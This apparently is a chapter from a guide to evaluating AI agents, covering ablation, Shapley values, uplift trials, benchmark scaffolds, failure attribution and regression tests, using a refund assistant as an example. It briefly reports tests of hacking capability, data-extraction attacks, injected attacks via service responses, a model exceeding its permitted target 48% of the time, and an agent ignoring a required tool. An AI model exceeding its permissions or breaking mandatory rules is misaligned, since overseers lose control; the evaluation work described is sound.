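Ablation is especially useful for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, that could cause serious harm if misused. If a model can do the harm alone, taking away its tools won't help much. If one tool makes the difference, the developer can withhold it or require approval for its use. If the danger comes from combining two tools, it may be enough never to give both to the same agent.

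### One model and two tools

Suppose the company that makes the refund assistant's model also sells it for general office work, with a web browser and a tool for running program code as optional extras. The company wants to know how much each tool adds to the model's hacking ability, so it tests four configurations on security tasks in a sandbox:

| Tools | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
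| Browsing | 15% |
| Code execution | 20% |
| Both | 45% |

The most common ablation removes one part at a time from the complete agent. Without browsing, success falls from 45% to 20%, so browsing seems to add 25 percentage points. Without code execution, it falls to 15%, so code execution seems to add 30. These estimates sum to 55 points, but the two tools together add only 35.

Adding one part at a time to the bare model instead undercounts the parts' combined effect. Browsing alone adds 5 points and code execution alone adds 10, which leaves 20 of the 35 points unexplained.

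A factorial design tests every combination and so reveals where those 20 points come from. They are the interaction, the extra success that appears only when the agent has both tools:

45 − 20 − 15 + 10 = 20.

The agent might, for instance, look up a program's documentation and then write code that uses what it found. Removing parts one at a time counts the gain from this interaction toward both tools, while adding them one at a time leaves it out. The interaction is still there when the tools' effects are multiplied instead of added. If browsing always multiplied success by 1.5 and code execution always doubled it, an agent with both would solve 30% of the tasks, still far below 45%.

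Estimating an interaction takes more runs than estimating a single success rate, because the errors in all four rates add to its uncertainty. With 100 different tasks in each configuration, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction is roughly 5 to 35 points. Using the same tasks in every configuration usually narrows the interval.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a method from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group earns together among its members. Here, it gives each component its average contribution over all the possible orders of adding the components. Browsing contributes 5 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added after code execution, so its Shapley value is 15. Code execution contributes 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added after browsing, so its Shapley value is 20.

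| Design | Browsing | Code execution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Add one | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 15 | 20 | 35 |

Shapley values always add up to the total gain. For component i among n components, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S is a group of components that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the success rate with only that group. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three components, this share is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two.

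The model itself can also count as a component. If the tools solve nothing without a model, the 45 points divide into about 24 for the model, 12 for code execution and 9 for browsing. Browsing's share drops from 15 to 9, even though the measurements are the same, because part of every gain is now attributed to the model. A statement such as "the model accounts for about half of the danger" therefore depends on which parts the analyst counted as components.

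Shapley values are also a poor guide to decisions about a particular agent. A developer whose agent already runs code should expect browsing to add 25 points, not its Shapley value of 15. The values are more useful for deciding which components to study first.

### More than two components

Every additional component doubles the number of combinations. The refund assistant's seven components have 128 combinations, which would take 12,800 runs at 100 runs each. Many of these combinations make no sense, such as a refund tool without a model.

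*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studies four aids for a coding agent (A, B, C and D) by testing eight of the 16 possible combinations: no aids, all four, and each of the six pairs. This design separates the effect of each aid from interactions between two aids. But it can't distinguish an interaction between A and B from one between C and D, because A and B match (both on or both off) exactly when C and D match. The researchers also tested a combination of three aids that the design had left out, because they predicted it would do best.

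A compromise that needs even less testing is to combine removal and addition. *The Little Scientist* (2026) tests a scaffold that makes an agent work like a scientist by making predictions, recording suspected causes and reviewing failed predictions. Four versions each remove or simplify one part, a fifth removes the whole scaffold, and a sixth removes the scaffold but gives the agent its files back. Removing everything at once is a useful check because parts that seem useless when removed individually may matter together.

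### What studies of agent modules have found

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The agent answered questions that require facts from several documents, scored by F1, and solved mathematics problems, scored by accuracy.

| Part | Shapley value, document questions | Shapley value, mathematics |
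|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection on its own work | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

A negative value means that the component lowered the score on average. Over ten repetitions on document questions, the agent with tools alone averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the complete agent. On mathematics problems, an agent with tools, reasoning and reflection solved 43%, while the complete agent solved 24%. Testing only the complete agent would have underestimated what this model could do.

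The values also change with the model. On document questions, adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised that of a larger Llama model from 0.369 to 0.441. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations tested scored almost the same. A developer who replaces the model therefore can't assume that a component that was harmless with the old model will be harmless with the new one.

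Liu computed exact Shapley values from all 32 combinations of components, but the scores behind them are noisy. In the single sweep of all combinations, removing memory from the complete agent raised its score from 0.210 to 0.254. Over ten repetitions, the same removal lowered the average score from 0.177 to 0.170. Liu repeated only 16 of the combinations this way, so the sign of small Shapley values, such as memory's, is uncertain.

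Liu also concluded that developers can assess each part independently, which goes too far. Liu found that adding up the parts' separate effects explained 92% of the variation in scores on document questions, but much of that variation probably comes from tool use alone, since agents with tools averaged 0.204 and agents without them averaged 0.043. The same data include parts that lowered scores in one combination and raised them in another, and a safety tester needs to find those cases.

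*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to four modules of an agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. In each of the 16 combinations, every module uses either the model under test or Llama 3 8B, a small model, so no module is removed. The Shapley value of planning therefore measures how much better the tested model plans than Llama does, not how much the agent needs planning.

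Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks without a planner, 50% with a weak one and 55% with a good one. Replacing the good planner with the weak one would lower the score by only 5 points, while removing it would lower the score by 35, so the replacement test understates how much planning adds. A similar error occurs when testers add a component that is weaker than the one an attacker would have. If the browser in the security tests can't fill in forms or log in, the result understates how much an ordinary browser would help an attacker.

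Both studies measured ordinary tasks, so they are evidence about the method and not about danger.

### Two filters that stop the same attacks

In the refund assistant, the input filter blocks requests for other customers' data, and the output filter blocks drafts that contain such data. Suppose a tester sends a set of attacks and counts how many obtain someone else's data:

| Filters in place | Successful attacks |
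|---|---|
| Both | 1% |
| Input filter only | 1% |
| Output filter only | 1% |
| Neither | 30% |

Removing only the input filter or only the output filter doesn't change the rate of successful attacks, so an ablation that removes one part at a time gives both filters a value of zero. An engineer might then switch off the output filter to make replies faster. If a colleague later switches off the input filter because of the same test, the rate of successful attacks rises to 30%, even though the test seemed to justify each change.

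Adding each filter alone to an unprotected product would credit it with preventing 29 points of harm. The two credits total 58 points, twice what the filters prevent together. The Shapley values, 14.5 each, add up to the correct total. However, only the four results in the table show that the shop could remove one filter, but not both, without increasing harm.

The second filter also provides backup when the first is down. The table does not show this benefit because both filters were working whenever the tester had them switched on. Suppose each filter is down 0.5% of the time and lets everything through while it is down. With one filter, outages allow an additional 0.005 × 29% ≈ 0.145% of attacks to succeed, or 145 in 100,000. With two filters that fail independently, outages allow less than one additional attack in 100,000 to succeed.

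Redundancy can hide a dangerous tool's contribution in the same way. If the code tool in the security example has internet access, the agent can use it to download web pages, so removing the browser may change very little. The tester should check the traces for such workarounds and block them before concluding that browsing adds nothing.

A comparison shows what a released product's safeguards contribute only if nothing else changes. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may well behave better, but these two figures can't measure the safeguards' contribution. That would require testing each model both with and without the safeguards.

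### People with and without AI help

A model can also be dangerous because of the help it gives a person. Researchers call the resulting improvement uplift. They measure it by comparing people who have a model and the internet with people who have only the internet, so the model is the component they remove.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five hands-on tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI help could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations.

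Four of the 77 participants with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it to about a quarter.

Partial progress gives a little more information. The group with AI help did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 monitored steps, more people in that group completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

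Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices also outscored experts using the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The studies probably differ partly because a model can supply much of the answer to a computer-based question, whereas laboratory work also depends on manual skill.

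In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On those tasks, testing a model and a novice together would underestimate the model's ability. In the laboratory, the model could do nothing without a person. Whether the model or its user limits performance therefore depends on the task, so a developer needs to test the model both alone and with a user.

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best available. It also ran them with the classifiers off, so it measured help from unprotected models. Estimating how much the classifiers reduce uplift would require a third group with the classifiers on.

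### One model in two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

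The set-up can also change which model looks most capable. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard set-up with 81.2%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in its results table.

More detailed figures exist for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score in both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

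| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from no effort to maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the standard set-up but only 1.9 in the adapted one, an interaction of −25.6 points. From the weakest configuration, the adapted set-up alone adds 61.5 points and maximum effort alone adds 27.5. These gains sum to 89.0, but making both changes adds only 63.4. Adding each part on its own overstates their combined contribution, and removing each on its own understates it, as with the two filters and unlike the security tasks. The Shapley values are 48.7 points for the set-up and 14.7 for effort.

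Extra effort might have shown a larger effect with harder games, because scores in the adapted set-up were already so close to 100% that there was almost no room for improvement. The Shapley value of effort also depends on the baseline. In the standard set-up, the model did worse with low effort than with none, so using low effort as the baseline would raise the value to 22.9.

The adapted set-up also cost about a third less at maximum effort ($17,332 vs. $26,098). A better scaffold can thus make a capability both stronger and cheaper to use, which matters if money is an attacker's main obstacle.

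The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers it fair to run a benchmark with general settings available to everyone who uses the developer's programming interface, but not with scaffolds built for the benchmark. This rule is sensible for comparing models, but a test for danger should also include purpose-built scaffolds, because attackers can build one for their exact task. A developer can report two results, one with the product as sold and one with the best scaffold its engineers could build in a stated time.

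### When a removal measures something else

A model that has learned to work with a tool may do badly without it for reasons unrelated to the tool's value. In the security example, the model might keep trying to open web pages after the tester has removed the browser, and use up its turns on failed calls. Its score then falls even on tasks that don't require the web, so the test overstates how much browsing adds and makes the model alone look safer than it is. The developer might conclude that withholding the browser is enough, even though a better prompt could get more out of the model alone.

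OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. The model scored 38.3% when the set-up kept its reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. Part of the 25-point gap must therefore come from the lost information, but part may come from the model working in a way it wasn't trained to.

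The two scores also don't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI changed both at once. Testing two more configurations, each with only one of the settings on, would allow the same calculation as for browsing and code execution.

To reduce the problem, the tester can remove mentions of the missing tool from the system prompt, check the traces for calls to it, and give the model a few practice tasks first. The tester can also repeat the ablation with a model that never trained with the tool. If that model's performance drops much less, the first model's larger drop may come partly from its training and not only from the tool's value.

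Better scaffolds can also appear after the test. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI published its improved set-up for the already available model on 29 July. A measured capability is therefore a lower bound on what people may later achieve with the same model, so a developer who sets a safety limit needs to leave a margin. At 45%, the agent with both tools would stay under a 50% limit on the security tasks, but a new scaffold that added six points would put it over.

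## Tracing a failure to the component that caused it

Ablation measures how much a component matters over many runs. When a single test fails, developers also need to know which component went wrong in that run and at which step. Finding this out is called failure attribution.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. A mistake at step t is then decisive if

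Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one is the decisive error.

### A wrong refund in seven steps

Suppose the shop has shortened its refund period for damaged goods from thirty days to fourteen. A customer reports that a $60 kettle arrived broken, and the assistant pays even though the kettle came twenty days ago:

1. The input filter lets the message through.
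2. The policy retriever returns last year's policy, with the thirty-day period.
3. The model calls the order lookup.
4. The order lookup returns the price and the delivery date.
5. The model accepts the thirty-day period and calls the refund tool.
6. The refund tool pays $60 without an employee's approval, because the amount is below $200.
7. The output filter passes a reply that promises the money.

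Zhang and colleagues' definition places the fault with the retriever at step 2. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, don't blame an early mistake if a later component had the job of catching it. If the system prompt tells the model to check the date of every policy, they would blame the model at step 5. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the earliest change to the database that makes the correct result unreachable, which is the payment at step 6. The customer sees only the reply at step 7, but a visible symptom may result from an earlier error, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

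### Replaying the run with one step corrected

In a counterfactual replay, the tester restores the product to its state just before a step, substitutes a corrected version of that step, and lets the rest of the run happen afresh. The model may answer differently each time, so the tester does this 20 times per step. The tester also replays the original step 20 times, to find out how often the run would have recovered anyway. A replay counts as right if the shop pays nothing and the reply gives the fourteen-day limit. Steps 1, 3 and 4 contain no mistake. With invented results, the other four might give:

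| Step | Correction | Right with the correction | Right with the original step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, policy retriever | Return the current policy | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5, language model | Refuse the refund and give the fourteen-day limit | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 6, refund tool | Reject refunds on orders delivered more than fourteen days ago | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 7, output filter | Block the reply | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

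Blocking the reply never prevents the failure, because the shop has already paid by then, so the tester can rule out the output filter. Correcting the retriever, the model or the refund tool prevents the failure in most replays. Twenty replays are too few to rank these three, since even the gap between 16 and 20 successes could be chance (p ≈ 0.11). The tester therefore applies the rule that the earliest decisive mistake counts, and attributes the failure to the retriever.

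The three successful corrections differ in what they show about how to repair the product. Returning the current policy fixes a fault in the document index. The correction at step 5 replaces a wrong decision with the right one, so it was almost bound to work, and it doesn't show how to get the model to decide correctly. The correction at step 6 tests a new rule in the refund tool, and that rule would also stop late refunds with other causes.

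*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turned this procedure into a benchmark. Agents did back-office work for a simulated online retailer, where the traps included outdated policies. Thirteen models then read 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps, and proposed one replacement action for each. The agent continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, and the score was the difference between the two success rates. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the runs, no model proposed a successful repair.

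Replaying the original action is an important control. When Canale and Soulis did this at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction. In one case, the agent failed all five times with a different refund amount proposed by a model, but succeeded three times out of five with the original amount.

They also accept more than one repair for the same failure. If an agent doesn't read the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, making it read the policy and making it pay the right amount are both valid repairs. This suits an operator who wants the product to work, but researchers studying why agents fail still need a rule for choosing between the two steps.

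### What each method costs and where it goes wrong

Replay is the most direct of seven common methods and usually uses the most resources. The reading times below come from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The counts of tokens, the word fragments that models process, come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o on long logs.

| Method | Cost per failure | Typical mistake |
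|---|---|---|
| A person reads the trace | 14 to 31 minutes | Judges the run against one idea of the right path |
| A model reads the whole trace at once | 17,000 tokens | Names the right component but the wrong step |
| A model reads step by step and stops at the first mistake | 88,000 tokens | Stops at an early slip that did no harm |
| A model repeatedly chooses the half that contains the mistake | 35,000 tokens | Discards the right half early on |
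| Comparison of many passed and failed runs | Dozens or hundreds of runs | Blames something that merely accompanies failure |
| Causal graph | A record of what each step used, plus the analysis | Misses a connection that the record lacks |
| Counterfactual replay | 160 runs in the kettle example | Restores the wrong state |

Bisecting the trace fails if any one choice is wrong. GPT-4o found the decisive step in only 6.9% of the long logs this way. An average log of 29 steps takes about five halvings, so this success rate corresponds to choosing the right half about 59% of the time, slightly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues did better by having a model read the whole log to identify the agent at fault, then read only that agent's actions step by step. This found the right step in 12.3% of the logs, but it used 149,000 tokens.

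To compare many runs, the tester looks for whatever is more common in the failures than in the passes. Suppose 40 of 200 test conversations fail, and the retriever returned the old policy in 36 of the failures and 24 of the passes. Conversations with the old policy failed 60% of the time (36 of 60), and the rest failed about 3% of the time (4 of 140). The old policy is a strong lead, but if customers with late claims tend to use words that match the old document, late claims might be the real cause.

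Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easily counts of successful attacks by delivery route can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through the responses of online services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the first figure alone does not show that agents handle services poorly. After adjustment for the type of attack, the data showed no clear difference between services and local files.

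A causal graph links each step to the later steps that used its output. The tester starts from the wrong payment and follows the links back to the refund call, the order details and the old policy. The tester can rule out the output filter because no links lead from it to the payment. *DCFA* (2026) uses such a graph because models that rely on their own reading tend to give shallow explanations of long traces. However, a link shows only that a step had the information, not that different information would have changed what it did. The graph also has to include indirect routes, such as a note saved in one conversation and read in another.

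### Replays that restore the wrong state

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Broke the System?* that replay can give unstable conclusions, because changing one step often changes the later prompts, tool results and interactions. In their method, one model proposes the step that caused the failure, several others review the same trace, and a vote weighted by stated confidence decides. They then use the votes and reviews to train the first model further.

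Repeating each replay and its control answers part of the objection, because the tester can then measure the variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise the opposite objection, that nobody can tell from reading a finished trace whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. Voting doesn't answer this objection, because several readers can all make the same wrong inference.

Replay depends on an accurate copy of the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored each one several times. The copies of each state always behaved like one another, but when the environment's tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies of 9 states behaved differently from the original run. At a 20% failure rate, the copies of 20 states did. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail.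 Once the researchers saved that position too, the copies of all 24 states matched the original run. The final outcomes were the same throughout, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the problem.

More replays don't remove an error of this kind, because averaging reduces random noise but generally not a systematic shift (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026). In the refund assistant, the date is an obvious source of such an error. A claim made on Monday, twelve days after delivery, is valid, but if the tester replays it on Friday without resetting the clock, the order is sixteen days old and the correct payment changes from $60 to nothing. The tester also has to restore the conversation and the payment records. Before correcting anything, it is worth replaying the run unchanged and comparing every tool result with the original trace.

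### Accuracy on Who&When

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the first widely used benchmark for failure attribution. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program generated all but one of the systems. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, marking the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

In the paper, reading the whole log at once identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, and reading it step by step identified the right step 14.2% of the time. The paper reports both figures as the results of a single best method. Both are simple averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have found the right step about 11.6% of the time, while reading the whole log at once found it 8.7% of the time.

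Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five on part of the benchmark, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
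| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 long logs. With a sample that small, the 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%, and the ranking of the models is uncertain.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of seven small open models. On short logs, the classifier picked the right step 37% to 48% of the time, while the same models picked it at most 24% of the time when asked directly. They conclude that the models' activations contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. But the classifier learned from the benchmark's labels, so it may also have picked up where in a log the experts tended to place the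 mistake.

### Fuller traces and longer runs

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from such a log. In the kettle example, a log without inputs shows the refund call but not the policy passage, so nobody can tell whether the retriever returned the wrong policy or the model misread the right one.

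Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, complete with inputs, tool results and descriptions of the system. A model that could search these traces found the right step this often:

| What the model could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full traces | 66% | 30% |
| Full traces and replay | 67% | 33% |

Removing only the inputs from the full traces lowered step accuracy to 19%, so the complete text each component received is among the most useful things to record. Replay added only about seven correct steps in 220 runs, probably because the model used it to check candidates it had already found by reading, which doesn't help when the right step isn't among them.

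Mistakes far from the end of a run are especially hard to find. In one of Chen and colleagues' three systems, step accuracy was 8% for mistakes in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 long failed runs, in which the decisive step came a median of 48 steps before the end. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method found that step in 13.2% of runs. A new method, which organises the candidate records and the instructions passed between agents, found it in 24.1% and named the responsible role in 51.1%.

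### When experts disagree about the cause

For a study by In and colleagues, three experts each read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good plan. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code.

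They therefore scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they ranked the steps, giving the most credit for ranking first the steps that all the experts had marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guessing. On long logs, asking two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model once each scored 0.50, higher than asking any one of them three times. According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

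This is only partly convincing. People who may mark any number of steps have more room to disagree than people who must choose the worst one. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who chose a single step, reached an agreement of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some disagreements are about facts. If two people disagree over whether the retriever or the output filter caused the wrong refund, replaying both corrections can settle it.

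### Failures without a decisive step

An assistant can also fail by stopping too early. Suppose it tells a customer with a valid refund claim that a colleague will be in touch, but then does nothing more. No step made the correct refund impossible, so there is no harmful action to find.

Naagarajan and Streif found that such omissions dominate the failures of small open models on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step, after which the correct result was out of reach. The others were labeled by convention at the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step. A rule that always picked the last step therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of these runs. On the failures with a verified decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

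To correct for this, they subtract the accuracy of the best rule that uses only position:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule.

Always naming the first step as the cause of the failure is correct for about 16% of Who&When's short logs, and always naming the last step is correct for about 12% of the long ones. The newer models in Zheng and colleagues' test beat these baselines by roughly 27 to 36 percentage points on short logs and 13 to 27 on long ones, so they are clearly using information in the logs.

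Replay reduces the advantage of rules that pick a step by its position in the run. When Canale and Soulis required GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 points to 28.1.

The share of omissions also depends on the agent and the task. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 87% of failures in τ²-Bench's telephone-support tasks had a verifiable decisive step. A tester should check whether the run contains a wrong step or lacks a necessary one before asking which step was wrong.

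### Right answers reached by wrong paths

If the kettle had come ten days ago, the payment would have been right despite the old policy. Testers can find such hidden faults by scoring each step of the runs that passed, checking whether every component had the right input and did its own job.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies step-level scoring to 1,000 runs of tool-using agents. Successful runs also contained incorrect steps, though a smaller share than failed runs. Cao and colleagues call a correct result that an agent reaches by breaking mandatory rules a "corrupt success", and they don't let high scores elsewhere offset the violation. In one example from *Willful Disobedience*, an agent was required to use a calculator tool but added $248 and $259 itself. The sum and the final result were correct, but the agent might make an error the next time it skips the calculator.

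Step scores can also reveal unnecessary actions and show that an agent acted correctly in a run marked as a failure. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a web agent that took 13 actions on a shopping task that needs nine. In another run, the agent chose the correct holiday rental and stopped at the payment page, as its training required, but the standard test recorded a failure.

The main drawback of scoring every step is false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, it flags 1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13% of flawless seven-step runs. Fixed checks avoid much of this problem. For example, a program that compares the version number of every retrieved policy with the current one would find the old document in the passed runs before the shop lost money on it.

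### Which attributions to act on

Some attributions are reliable enough to start a repair immediately. If the trace shows that a component broke its specification, such as a retriever that returned a withdrawn policy, the developers should fix it whether or not it caused this failure. Patterns across many failures are also fairly reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all three ways of reading logs correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, though they usually got the step wrong. If a model attributes 25 of 40 failed refunds to the retriever, the developers have good reason to inspect the retriever first.

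A claim about which step caused a failure in a long run needs to be checked with a replay before anyone acts on it. A model that identifies the right step 35% of the time would name the wrong one in about 26 of 40 failures. A replay is also necessary if the suggested repair would weaken a safeguard or change the model's instructions, since either could cause new failures elsewhere. Before saying that the model ignored a warning, a reader needs to check that the warning arrived in time, as He and colleagues found with false success reports.

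Agreement between models helps to decide which step to replay first. In Canale and Soulis' benchmark, two models chose the same step 62% of the time. Corrections at the step that most other models had chosen raised the success rate by 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 points for corrections elsewhere. In *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), an analysis model first compares successful and failed runs, and uses replay only if the cause is still unclear.

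Testing one suspected step takes 20 replays with the correction and 20 without. At the 14.5 cents per conversation that Barres and colleagues paid, this costs at most $5.80, less than the cost of half an hour of an engineer's time. If the correction does no better than the original step, the tester moves on to the next suspected step. If no single correction helps, the run may contain several independent mistakes, and the tester can try correcting two steps at once.

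## Retesting after a component changes

Once the shop's developers have traced a wrong refund to last year's policy, they will probably rebuild the document index. The rebuild may fix that error but also change which passages the retriever returns for hundreds of other questions. If the product handled a case correctly before a change but fails it afterwards, testers call the failure a regression.

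Seven kinds of change call for a retest:

| What changes | Example in the refund assistant | Possible regression |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | The shop moves to a newer model | The model issues refunds before it has looked up the order |
| Prompt | A new line asks for shorter replies | Refusals no longer give a reason |
| Filter | The output filter becomes stricter | It blocks replies that contain the customer's own address |
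| Tool | The order lookup starts to return prices in cents | The approval rule reads the wrong amount |
| Document store | The shop adds a policy for clearance goods | The retriever returns it for ordinary orders |
| Ranking method | The retriever starts to favour recent documents | A news item displaces the refund policy |
| Supplier's silent update | The provider changes how it runs the model | Any failure the model can cause |

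Several of these changes leave the shop's own code untouched, so a team that retests only after code changes will miss them. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, therefore treats "instability under change" as a separate risk, alongside factual errors and privacy leaks. In Paul and Nandy's retrieval pipeline, for example, the index rebuild went unnoticed for eleven days.

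A retest has seven steps:

1. Keep a fixed suite of test cases that includes every past failure.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same cases, from the same starting states.
3. Run the old version a second time to measure how much its results vary by chance.
4. Compare the results case by case.
5. Apply release rules written before the run.
6. Give the new version to a few customers first, then to more.
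7. Keep the old version ready for use.

The test cases stay fixed, but their correct answers sometimes change. When the shop shortens its refund period from thirty days to fourteen, the assistant should start refusing claims made on day twenty. A suite that still lists a refund as the correct answer would report the refusal as a regression.

A new model may also need a new prompt. Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, recommend reusing the test cases from the first release, but expect the prompt to need about as much work as it would for a new application, though they don't measure this. If they are right, developers should adapt the prompt and test again when a new model fails with the old one. They should hold back some test cases while adapting the prompt, because a prompt tuned on the whole suite will do better on those tests than in use by customers.

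### Comparing two versions on 500 cases

Suppose the shop tests a new model on 500 cases and the pass rate rises from 90% to 91%:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The pass rate rises by only five cases, but 65 results have changed. McNemar's test checks whether the new passes outnumber the new failures by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 435 cases with the same result in both versions. If neither version is better overall, each of the other 65 is equally likely to be a new failure or a new pass, like a coin toss. With b new failures and c new passes, the usual formula is

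χ² = (c − b)² / (b + c) = (35 − 30)² / 65 ≈ 0.38.

The difference is not significant at the 5% level, which would require a test statistic above 3.84. An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion, since 65 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 30 about 62% of the time. The split would have to be at least 41 to 24 to be significant.

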